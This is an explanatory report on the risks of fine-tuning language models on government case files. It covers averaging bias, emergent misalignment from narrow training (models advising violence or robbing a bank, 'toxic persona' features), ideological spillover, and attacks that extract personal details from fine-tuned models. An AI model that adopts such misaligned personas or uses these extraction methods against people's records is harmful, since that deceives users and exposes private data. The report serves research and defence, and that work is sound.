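Here c is the score the case deserves under the law, b is a bias that all the officials share, sⱼ is how much stricter official j is than the average, and e is the effect of accidental factors, such as the outcome of the previous case. Averaging over many officials shrinks sⱼ and e towards zero but leaves b unchanged. For example, if officials' strictness typically varies by 20 points, the average of 100 officials typically varies by only 2, but if they all add 10 points for a certain nationality, the average still includes those 10 points.

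In practice only one official decides each case, so a model has to average over cases that look similar. This works less well for unusual cases, and badly if lenient and strict officials handle different kinds of people.

Removing the quirks is valuable. Nobody should lose an asylum claim because of the judge's previous case, and no agency can afford to have 100 judges hear every claim. The model of New York's judges did better than the judges, presumably because it lacked their quirks. A shared bias is also easier to find in one model than in hundreds of people, because testers can change one trait at a time, as the reporters did in Rotterdam.

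But applicants who could get either a strict judge or a lenient one have at least some chance of a fair hearing, while a biased model gives the same wrong answer every time. Officials who disagree with their colleagues are also sometimes right, like the few Australian tribunal members who rejected income averaging.

An agency could let the model handle the cases on which officials agree and send the rest to a person. The model's probabilities might show which cases officials disagree on, since they should be near 50% where officials are split. But in the kidney experiment, the fine-tuned models were bad at telling where people had been undecided. It would be safer to have several officials independently decide the same sample of cases, and then check whether the model is unsure about the ones they disagreed on.

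Averaging also mixes old policies with new ones. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) cites official Czech figures on child custody after divorce. Courts gave sole custody to the mother in 86.6% of cases in 2012 but only 64.5% in 2024. If the share fell steadily and the number of cases stayed about the same, a model trained on all those years without dates would learn a rate of about 76%, which was well out of date by 2024.

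Giving more weight to recent judgments would help with a gradual change like this, but not with a new law. Czech law stopped distinguishing between sole, alternating and joint care in January 2026. Judges now decide how to divide the child's time between the parents, so most older judgments don't contain the kind of answer a model would have to give.

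## Does training on one kind of record change a model's behaviour elsewhere?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this on state records. The homelessness audit scored only housing predictions, and the kidney study tested models on the same kind of choice they had been trained on. The closest evidence comes from models fine-tuned on other text, such as faulty code, bad advice and slanted answers about economics. In those experiments, a few hundred examples on one subject were often enough to change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. There are decent arguments both for and against expecting the same effect from ordinary case files.

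### From insecure code to bad advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for harmful behaviour on many unrelated tasks after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example.

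In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then tested whether the effect was limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including law, health and personal finance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers and asked each resulting model 44 open-ended questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malice towards people or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

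Models trained on any of the sets of wrong answers became broadly misaligned, but those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is worrying for agencies because a badly reasoned refusal letter usually looks plausible.

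Wang and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers in the training data. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when three quarters were wrong. An agency therefore has no single safe proportion of errors to aim for.

### Persona features

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This tool breaks the numbers inside a network into features, about 2.1 million in this case, and only a few are active at any moment. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm.

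The researchers identified the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then turned them up or down to see how the model's behaviour changed. Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

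A language model's original training text contains many kinds of character, including some who give terrible advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens such a character because this makes all 6,000 wrong answers more likely at once, which is an easy way to reduce the loss. The model would then also take on the character's attitudes to money, violence and other people.

The experiments that turn features up and down are good evidence that the features affect behaviour, but weaker evidence about why training strengthens them. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of emergent misalignment as contested. If the explanation is right, though, the effect of training on an agency's files depends on the kind of character who would have written them.

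### Human mistakes did much less damage

A language model wrote all of that bad advice because it was told to, whereas people write most case files. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-4o on human mistakes: 6,000 insecure functions from public code, about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions, and nearly 1,900 general questions and answers that were broken or violated content rules.

After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only when it had also become slightly incoherent. Versions that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. Training on flawed human data was only slightly worse than training on good human data, and not consistently so, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. When GPT-4o lightly reworded some of the human text before training, the models became more coherent and less misaligned, so the unfamiliar style, rather than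 the mistakes, probably caused part of the problem.

The one exception was a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, for instance by recommending suicide to people who had asked about everyday problems. Training it on harmless human data raised its misalignment to as much as three times the original level, mostly in the areas where it was already bad. An agency should therefore test a model for existing faults before fine-tuning it, even if the records are harmless.

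Given these results, ordinary files are unlikely to turn a well-made model malicious. The results provide less evidence about milder changes, because a caseworker's notes often express an attitude towards a person, unlike bad code or wrong sums, and the 44 questions were not designed to detect a slight distrust of claimants.

The damage from insecure code was also easy to reverse. After the researchers trained the misaligned model on fewer than 200 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, though some remained slightly above their original levels. An agency could add a short final round of similar training, but it would have to check that the model retained what it had learned about claims.

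Prevention may be harder, because buying a well-behaved model is not enough protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that models whose original training was designed to make them better behaved were still vulnerable to emergent misalignment.

### Accurate answers with a slant

Official text is usually accurate but emphasises what matters to the agency, and most of it is neither insecure nor malicious. The closest published experiment is in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), by Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, which used sets of 50 to 200 defensible answers.

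The main sets contain 200 technical questions about economics, such as what the best tax base is. Each question has a right-leaning answer that stresses efficiency and incentives, a left-leaning one that stresses inequality and market failures, and a balanced one. The answers are in dry academic prose and avoid parties, politicians and social issues. Anthropic's Claude wrote them, the researchers reviewed them, and every set passed OpenAI's moderation check. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set.

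They called the result ideological generalisation, meaning that a model picks up an outlook from narrow data and applies it to subjects that were never in the data. They measured it in two ways. Breadth is how many other subjects the outlook reaches. A second model gives each answer a score s from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing), and the shift on a prompt p is

Δ(p) = s̄(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄(p, original model)

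where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. On criminal justice, for example, the original model averaged about 0.65. Training on left-leaning economics raised this by 0.19, to about 0.84, although none of the training questions were about crime.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
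| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace policy advice | 50 | +0.152 |
| Left-leaning think tanks | 92 | +0.11 |
| Right-leaning think tanks | 147 | −0.07 |

The shifts extended to subjects including the environment, medicine and personal relationships. Answers to a control set of neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The models stayed about as good at school maths, so an ordinary check of their abilities would not have revealed the shifts.

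The workplace set, which contains professional advice on hiring, performance reviews and office rules, looks the most like something an agency might use. One answer urges caution about requiring everyone to come to the office five days a week, because such rules are hardest on carers and disabled employees. Training on just 50 answers like this moved the model about 90% as far as training on the 200 left-leaning economics answers did. However, Graham and colleagues compared this model only with the original GPT-4.1, not with one trained on neutral answers to the same workplace questions.

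The think-tank sets matter because people wrote their answers, which came word for word from explainers published by organisations such as the Heritage Foundation and the Economic Policy Institute. The shifts were smaller but still in the expected directions. On questions designed to provoke extreme views, the share of highly extreme answers rose from 0.4% to 24.7% after training on the right-leaning set and to 5.1% after training on the left-leaning one. However, these texts are openly political, and some of the left-leaning ones cover subjects that were also in the test. Case files are less political but, like the explainers, come from an organisation with a consistent point of view.

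The researchers also measured amplification, which is how much further fine-tuning moves a model than showing it a few examples in a prompt. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers and told it to continue in the same way on all subjects. On economics, the right-leaning examples shifted the model by −0.21, most of the −0.26 shift from fine-tuning. On the ten other subjects, they shifted it by only about −0.01 on average. Left-leaning examples, however, produced a shift of around 0.15, most of what fine-tuning achieved.

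An agency could run a quick first test by putting a few old files in a prompt and asking the model about an unrelated subject. If the files change its answers, that would be a warning, though a lack of change would prove little, as the right-leaning examples show.

### Is it the slant, or the fine-tuning?

The models trained on balanced economics also changed, and this weakens some of the more striking results.

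| Test | Original model | Trained on right-leaning answers | Trained on balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme right-wing content, GPT-4.1 (0 to 1) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Political Compass, economic axis, GPT-4.1 (negative is left) | −8.38 | −4.00 | −3.50 |
| Average shift on other subjects, Gemma 3 12B | 0 | −0.039 | −0.060 |

On all three tests, training on balanced answers moved the model at least as far to the right as training on right-leaning ones. The last row shows a repeat of the experiment on a smaller Google model. Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics is itself to the right of GPT-4.1's usual views. Training in a dry academic style may also weaken some of the model's habits, whatever the content. Either way, a comparison with the original model can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

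The difference between the left-leaning and right-leaning models is much better evidence. They were trained on the same questions in the same style, but their average shifts differ by about 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.13 for Gemma. So slant in accurate text does spread to other subjects, by an amount that depends on the model.

Other experiments found changes after harmless training. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks such as summarising text affected models' political scores. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained models to support certain sports teams, and some of their political answers changed. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained models on harmless data about aesthetic preferences and on toilet humour. The standard test classed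 5.9% and 4.5% of the models' coherent answers as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used malicious code. Either harmless data can cause emergent misalignment, or the test also picks up other changes. An agency that saw a similar figure after training on its files couldn't attribute it to the files without a control.

The tone of training data can affect a model's behaviour even when the facts don't change. Graham and colleagues wrote two sets of accurate answers about food safety, one in the voice of a scientist and one in the voice of a wellness magazine that talks about purity and contamination, and trained a model on each. They then gave the models messages from users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and scored how firmly the models objected. The original model scored 0.74, the one trained on the scientific voice 0.82, and the one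 trained on the wellness voice 0.58. This suggests that training on state records could change a model's behaviour if the decisions are correct but written in a suspicious tone.

### Mixing in other data

The researchers added 200 generic questions and answers to the 200 economics ones to dilute the slant. The model trained on left-leaning economics kept about half of its shift, which remained detectable on all ten other subjects. The model trained on right-leaning economics kept a detectable shift on only two. Generic data therefore helps but doesn't reliably remove a slant, and it worked less well when the slant matched the model's existing lean. If a model already tended to doubt people who ask for money, adding generic data might do little to stop files written with the same suspicion from reinforcing it.

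A more targeted method is to stop fine-tuning from changing the parts of the network that link different subjects. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a small model trained on right-leaning political text. The model's views still shifted on the training subject, but they shifted less on other subjects. To adapt this for case files, an agency would need to know which parts of the network cause suspicion learned in one task to affect another.

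The simplest precaution is to use the fine-tuned model only for the task it was trained on and an unmodified model for everything else. This costs more to run, but it prevents the claims model from giving distrustful answers in a general helpline chat.

### Finding the examples that cause the effect

Removing the worst examples before training would be better still, but they are hard to identify. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues estimated how much each piece of bad advice contributed to misalignment. They compared how training on each example would change the model's weights with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. They then retrained models on different selections of the examples to test the estimates.

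A small open model trained on nearly 6,000 pieces of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the fifth with the highest estimated influence reduced it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to nearly 55%. The amount of bad advice is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm it does.

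Clearly wrong or overconfident examples tended to have more influence, but this explained only part of the pattern. Paulo and colleagues say they found no convincing reason for the rest. The most influential examples also differed between models, so an agency that cleaned its files for one model might have to repeat the work when it bought another.

Reading the training data isn't enough to predict these changes reliably either. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to read samples of training data and predict which kinds of misbehaviour would increase after fine-tuning. The score was how often a model gave a higher probability to a case where misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

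The researchers' own system reached 0.80. It relied mostly on how consistently and deliberately the data encouraged bad behaviour, so scattered errors counted for less than a coherent pattern. This suggests that archives may be riskier when an unlawful rule produced thousands of similar decisions, as Robodebt did. However, Chen and colleagues trained on sets of only 1,000 examples and measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. Using the system to remove suspect examples from ordinary chat data improved the models' results on such questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in open conversation.

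### Testing against a matched control

In 2026, Domingues and colleagues published a test that deals with several of these problems. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, so that only the answers differed.

They removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that the usual questions include one about making a quick buck. A model trained on risky financial advice may answer that question badly because of what it learned about finance, even if its behaviour on other subjects hasn't changed. Likewise, if an agency's model refused a claim for a benefit it wasn't trained on, that would be weak evidence that it had become distrustful in general.

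The test covers eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, and measures each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. If a model discriminated in 20% of its answers before and 36% afterwards, Δ would be 0.16/0.80 = 0.2. On average, the harmful sets raised discrimination by 0.24 on this scale, while the controls changed it by −0.01. Good answers to the same questions thus caused almost no harm of this kind, even though balanced economics answers had changed GPT-4.1's politics.

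Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions researchers have used most often, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18. An agency that ran only the popular test could miss the very change it should worry about most. (The control for insecure code was the one that used mostly different prompts, so this figure is less certain than the others.)

The two newest models changed least. Averaged over all eight kinds of misbehaviour and all 13 datasets, Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.08 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.001, while the most affected model shifted by 0.57. Newer models may be more robust, but Gemma-4-31B still became considerably more deceptive, and Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because the fine-tuning method adjusted only some parts of its unusual network. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so they don't know how much the results would vary between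 runs.

### Could files full of refusals teach distrust?

The hypothesis about state records is that fine-tuning a model on files in which officials doubt and refuse claimants makes it more likely to doubt or turn away honest people in unrelated tasks than fine-tuning it on neutral answers to the same files would.

One reason to expect training on one kind of record to change a model's behaviour elsewhere is that the training loss pushes the model towards the officials' refusal rate. If officials refused 70% of the claims in the files and the original model would have refused 20%, raising its probability of refusal to 70% for every claim would cut its average loss from about 1.19 to 0.61. The model could do this by learning a general distrust of people who ask for help, and its original training text surely contains many suspicious officials to imitate. This pressure would be absent if the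 original model already refused 70% of claims, so the risk is probably greatest when an agency refuses far more claims than the original model would.

But the model could reduce the loss just as much by learning to refuse more often only when it sees a benefit file. Case files have a distinctive format, so this should be easy to learn. Researchers therefore can't tell from the loss whether the model learned to refuse more often in general or only on benefit files.

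Whether a model's behaviour changes elsewhere also depends on what the files contain. Most archives include both awards and refusals, and a model has to read the facts to tell them apart, so training rewards attention to evidence more than a fixed attitude. Many refusals are also correct and politely worded, and a neutral letter explaining that someone earns too much to qualify is very different from advice to rob a bank.

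Archives of unlawful decisions are more worrying. Reviewers in Michigan reversed 85% of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone, whereas a quarter of wrong answers was enough to cause misalignment when GPT-4o was trained on health advice. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-4o could probably tell that the health advice was wrong. If a claimant was refused because a landlord's letter was missing, the refusal looks correct from the file, and a model has no reason to associate it with a dishonest or cruel character. But a capable model could see that a finding of deliberate fraud doesn't follow from a file with no evidence of intent.

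It seems plausible that the model would become mildly distrustful of claimants in the agency's other tasks, particularly if the files are one-sided and suspicious in tone. Broad malice seems unlikely, because training on human-written mistakes did little harm. These are guesses based on experiments with other kinds of data, and an agency could measure the effect directly with fairly little effort.

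### An experiment that would test it

An agency could start with 4,000 files of people who were correctly refused a benefit and have a language model prepare four versions of each. Officials would check a sample.

| Version | Facts in the file | Answer the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious refusal | The claimant is not entitled | Refusal, with the official's doubts about her honesty |
| Neutral refusal | The same | The same refusal and legal reason, without the doubts |
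| Correct award | One fact changed, so that she is entitled | Award, in neutral words |
| Wrongful refusal | The same changed fact | Refusal, in neutral words |

Comparing suspicious refusals with neutral ones isolates the effect of tone. Neutral refusals and correct awards are both lawful, so a difference in their effects would come from learning to refuse. Wrongful and neutral refusals differ in whether the facts justify refusing.

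The same language model should lightly reword the answers in all four versions, because rewording changed the results in the OpenAI study. Another run on the officials' unedited text would show whether the rewording had removed the effect. Each version needs about five training runs with different random starting points, on at least two original models, because models vary so much.

The researchers would then give the models tasks unrelated to the benefit, such as summarising a medical letter, helping a tenant complain about a broken boiler, or deciding whether a customer's request for a refund is plausible. Half of the messages would come from people whose stories fit the evidence, and the rest would contain a real contradiction. Reviewers would record whether each answer questioned the person's honesty, demanded unnecessary proof or withheld help, without knowing which model wrote it.

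The main measure is the rate of unfounded doubt, the share of honest people whom a model treats with suspicion:

spillover = doubt rate after suspicious refusals − doubt rate after neutral refusals

The contradictory stories help distinguish a model that has learned to check evidence, which an agency should welcome, from one that has become more suspicious in general. The first would catch more of the contradictory stories without doubting more honest people, while the second would doubt both groups more.

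The test has to be fairly large. If the neutral model's replies expressed doubt about 5% of honest messages, researchers would need about 2,200 different honest messages per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. They should also vary the names and backgrounds in the messages, because an average could hide a rise that affected only migrants or young people.

If spillover appeared, the researchers could repeat the training with generic data mixed in, or add a few hundred ordinary helpful answers at the end, and check whether this removed the doubt while keeping decisions on claims accurate. If spillover didn't appear in any version, including wrongful refusals and the untouched text, the agency would have good evidence that its files were safe in this respect for the models it had tested. A result from polite benefit letters wouldn't be enough to judge fraud interviews or asylum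 refusals, where officials express far more disbelief.

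## Can personal records be recovered from the trained model?

Yes, but current attacks recover only some details about some people, and attackers often can't tell which of their guesses are right. In the most relevant experiment, an attacker who knew only a person's name could produce a list of 50 cities that included the right one for about one person in six. The same attack on a model not trained on the data worked for one person in nine. Attackers do better if they know more about the person or about how the files are written.

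Nobody seems to have published an attack on a language model that an agency fine-tuned on its own files. The evidence comes from models trained on email addresses, published court cases, German hospital records and data about invented people.

### Why case files invite memorization

A model memorizes a training example when it stores the example closely enough to reproduce it later. An extraction attack queries the model to recover memorized text or personal details. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues used such an attack to extract parts of a language model's training data and found that a model can memorize text that appears only once in that data, according to *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026).

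Fine-tuning trains a model to memorize anything that no general rule can predict. Suppose a refusal letter contains an eight-digit case number, and the model initially gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1. The loss on the number is −8 ln 0.1, or about 18.4, compared with 1.61 for the word "refused" in the first section's example. Knowing benefit law doesn't help to predict the digits, so the model can reduce this loss only by memorizing them. If it memorizes them well enough to give each digit a probability of 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.08.

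A model usually needs several passes through the data to memorize personal details. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Das, Kolling and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four open models on simulated customer-service chats and invented biographies. At first the models predicted order numbers, phone numbers and similar identifiers much worse than ordinary words, but they learned the identifiers as training went on.

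Models memorize records more easily when the dataset is small. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text into which they had inserted biographies, cases from the European Court of Human Rights and other documents a known number of times. The models memorized a document better when it made up a larger share of the training text or appeared near the end of training, and they forgot documents that appeared only in the first quarter. An agency's files are a small dataset that the model sees last, so they are probably easy to memorize, although Wei and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning.

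The same person also tends to appear in many documents, such as an application, a decision and an appeal. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded versions of invented biographies instead of exact copies, and could still retrieve the personal details. When a biography appeared many times, an attacker who knew only the name did better against the larger model if it had been trained on reworded versions than if it had been trained on exact copies. Models seem to learn the fact itself from different wordings, not just one sentence that contains it.

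Adding other people's records to the training data can also make a person's record easier to extract. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, GPT-2-XL, on text containing email addresses that each appeared once. They extracted 57 addresses from a model trained on half of the collection, but 283 from a model trained on all of it. Addresses that were in the data from the start became easier to extract after the researchers added new ones. Sometimes an address became extractable only when later training text contained a similar name. An agency that updates its model with new files every month therefore can't rely on a test it ran before those updates.

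### What an attacker can recover from a name

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, ran the experiment closest to an agency's situation. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned them to invented people, and had a language model extend each question into a longer conversation. In the added parts, the user might ask for help with an email to a doctor or with a court filing, and the assistant's reply included personal details such as an address or date of birth. Each invented person appeared in about two or three conversations on average.

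The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, for five passes through this data. Their attack prompts the model to complete a sentence about a named person and collects the 50 most promising answers. For cities and birth dates, it also gives lower scores to answers that the model would give about anyone. The attacker can't see the model's weights but can see the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

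Given only a person's name, the attack on the medical model found the right email address for 15.85% of people, the right city for 15.74% and the right date of birth for 0.19%. Before fine-tuning, the same attack found 7.88% of the email addresses, because people often put their names in them, and 11.08% of the cities. Fine-tuning therefore exposed the email addresses of about 80 more people in every 1,000, and the cities of about 47 more. The city figures exclude New York and Los Angeles, which the original model guessed for nearly everyone.

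The attacker still has to pick the right answer from the list. With only five guesses, the attack succeeded for 4.64% of email addresses and 2.48% of cities. A list of 50 is more useful to someone who can check the answers, for instance by emailing every address.

### How much more knowledge helps

Furukawa and Oprea repeated the attack with more information about each person. The table gives the share of people in the medical data for whom the right answer was among 50 guesses.

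| What the attacker knows besides the name | City, before fine-tuning | City, after | Email, after | Birth date, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.08% | 15.74% | 15.85% | 0.19% |
| A short summary of the symptoms | 12.06% | 20.00% | 20.73% | 0.44% |
| Background such as age, gender and race | 12.39% | 20.85% | 21.10% | 1.46% |
| The subject and format of the data, but nothing about the person | 7.58% | 22.30% | 21.10% | 0.19% |
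| The person's record with personal details removed | 8.03% | 22.63% | 20.78% | 2.56% |

The fourth row should concern agencies most. An attacker who imitated the usual wording of the training data and made up a complaint, such as a headache, found cities and email addresses about as often as an attacker who had the person's own redacted record. Agencies send standard letters to thousands of people, so anyone who has received one knows the format.

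The birth dates were practically safe. If birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, 50 random guesses would include the right date about 0.27% of the time, so the name-only result is no better than chance. An attacker who knew someone's exact age could list 50 dates from the right year and succeed about 14% of the time without any model.

The legal data gave similar results for email addresses. When the attacker had only a name, the attack's success rate rose from 6.12% before fine-tuning to 14.88% afterwards. The attack also found about 36% of the cities after fine-tuning, but it found about 30% with the original model, because many of the invented people lived in the same few places. A welfare office that serves one city would have the same problem. Street addresses would be a much better test there, since a correct guess of the city would not show that the attack had recovered a record.

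Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent link between the number of times a personal detail appeared, which was always fewer than ten, and the attack's success. In the hospital data, Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often they could extract it. But repetition clearly matters at higher counts. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the larger of Wei and colleagues' models could identify a missing detail almost every time if the attacker supplied the rest. An agency can't assume that someone who appears in only two documents is safe, and someone who appears in dozens is probably at greater risk.

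Larger models may leak more. Furukawa and Oprea tried to recover email addresses using a summary of the symptoms and five guesses. Fine-tuning raised the share they recovered by 4.78 percentage points for the 7B model and 13.84 points for a 14B model, but slightly lowered it for a 3B model. Szep and colleagues found no consistent increase with size among models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best models of 2026 are far larger than all of these, so it is hard to say how much they would leak.

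### Why answers leak more than questions

The training loss penalises the model for failing to predict the recorded answer, but not for failing to predict the file. If the claimant's address is in the answer, for example at the top of a refusal letter, every training pass directly pushes the model to reproduce it. If the address is only in the file, training pushes the model to store it only if doing so helps predict the answer. Furukawa and Oprea therefore made sure personal details appeared in the assistant's replies, so their results may overstate the risk for a model that only writes "award" or "refuse".

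Details in the input can still leak, though the evidence is weaker. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans, using 26,306 discharge summaries from a German university hospital. The task didn't require anyone's name. The researchers then gave each model the text that came just before a name in the records, plus the name's first letter. A 1B model completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards, but both totals covered only 15 different names. An 8B model did so 83 times before fine-tuning and 48 times afterwards. Since both models got names right before fine-tuning, some correct completions were good guesses at common names.

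Agencies can train the model to write the decision and the legal reason with blanks for the name, address and case number, then have ordinary software fill in the blanks. This helps only if engineers compute the loss on the answers alone, because training the model to predict the whole file trains it to reproduce every detail in the file.

### Who already knows part of a file?

The attacks that use extra knowledge are plausible because many people know part of an official file. A former partner in a custody case knows the other parent's name, age, children and old address, and may be looking for the new one. An employer who disputes an unemployment claim has read some of the claimant's account. Contractors may receive redacted files to test a model with, which gives them both access to the model and the most detailed knowledge in Furukawa and Oprea's table. The model could then help them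 undo part of the redaction.

Opposing parties would also need access to the model. They would have it if the agency used the same model in a public chatbot, which is another reason not to use a model trained on claims for the general helpline. Staff already have access, and the greater danger among them is someone who is allowed to use the model but not to see the original file, such as a clerk in another department. A dishonest caseworker who can open the file has no need to extract it from the model.

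### Rotterdam's web page

Training data can also leak without any attack on a model. When Lighthouse Reports asked Rotterdam for the training data of its welfare fraud model, the city refused on privacy grounds and instead sent a web page with charts of each variable's distribution. The reporters found real rows of training data in the page's source code.

The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but they held enough detail about each person that someone who knew a claimant well might have recognised them. Rotterdam said "this should not have happened" and reported the release to its privacy officer. The reporters restricted access to the data and decided to delete it after publication.

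The leak came from the work around the model, not the model, and it exposed accurate data rather than lists of guesses. Every training project creates more copies of the records, such as cleaned files, test sets, charts for managers and logs of the model's answers. For most agencies, careless handling of these copies is probably a bigger risk than a skilled attack on the model, and it is cheaper to prevent.

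### Removing names and repeated records

The obvious defence is scrubbing, which means removing personal details before training. Furukawa and Oprea tried Presidio, a widely used free tool from Microsoft. It found every email address and nearly every name, but missed 38% of locations. It also masked far too much. Only 13% of the text it masked as dates was a date, and the rest included medication doses.

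The masks used to scrub the training data also appeared in the models' answers. When a task required personal details the user had just supplied, such as writing an email to a doctor, the model trained on scrubbed medical data gave an answer free of leftover masks only 64.3% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the legal model. The researchers measured what the scrubbing tool missed but not how often their attack worked against the scrubbed models, so it remains uncertain how much scrubbing helps.

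Software designed for one kind of document can do better, as the German justice ministries' tool did on court judgments. Replacing each person's name with one invented name throughout a file would also help, by avoiding the confusion over parents in the Canadian child welfare notes.

Removing duplicates reduces the risk from exact copies, such as the same letter saved in two folders. It protects a claimant much less when their address appears in twelve different letters, because models can learn a fact from varied wordings. An agency could limit the number of documents per person, but it would lose most of the data on long and complicated cases, which are often the ones where it most needs help.

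Engineers can also change how they train the model. Das and colleagues found that LoRA protected identifiers nearly as well as differential privacy, which guarantees a limit on how much any one record can change the model. LoRA trains only a small number of added weights, which also saves computing power, so an agency has little reason not to try it first. But LoRA offers no such guarantee, and the hospital models that completed patients' records with the right names had been trained with a version of it.

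### Limiting access, or not training on the files at all

An agency can restrict who may use the model, limit the number of queries, and hide the probabilities of possible next words, which Furukawa and Oprea's attack needs. Keeping the weights secret isn't enough, because the attack also worked on a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers could reach only through an online service that showed the 20 most likely next words. With only a name and 50 guesses, they found 13.18% of email addresses, up from 5.45% before fine-tuning. Hiding the probabilities would make this attack harder, but Borkar and colleagues extracted email addresses using only the text their models generated.

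Filters can block answers that contain an address or a case number. But a model that drafts letters has to include such details, and a filter can't easily distinguish the claimant's address from someone else's. Filters also leave the memorized details in the weights, where anyone with a copy of the model can look for them.

Retrieval avoids most of these problems because it keeps the files out of the weights. The system can also check that the user is allowed to open a file before adding it to the prompt. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that adds encryption and "zero-trust" rules, under which the system trusts no user or program by default. The agency can still fine-tune the model on invented files to teach it the right format and tone.

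The drawback is that a mistake in the permissions can reveal an entire file, word for word. But agencies already have to manage this risk in their ordinary databases, and they can check a list of permissions much more easily than a model's weights.

### Taking a sealed record out of a model

Courts sometimes seal a record, which hides it from the public, or expunge it, which usually means erasing it. A clerk can do this by restricting or deleting the record's entry in a database. A fine-tuned model has no such entry, because training spread the record's influence across its weights. The model could also have learned about a conviction from other documents that mention it, such as an appeal judgment, a probation report or a benefit file.

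The reliable way to remove a record is to fine-tune the original model again without it. Retraining would be extremely expensive for a company that trains a large model from scratch, but an agency that fine-tunes a small model on tens of thousands of files could do it regularly. Staff would first have to find every document that mentions a sealed case, and afterwards delete all copies of the old model. Until the next round of training, the model in use would still contain records that a court had ordered sealed.

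Retraining a model without one person's data can also expose someone else's. Borkar and colleagues removed every email address they had managed to extract, retrained the model, and attacked it again with the same prompts. This time they extracted addresses that the first attack had missed, and it took four rounds of removal before the attack found none. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining on the full data revealed fewer addresses, so chance alone doesn't explain the result. The first model had almost memorized the newly exposed addresses. An agency that removes a sealed record should therefore repeat its privacy tests for the people whose records remain.

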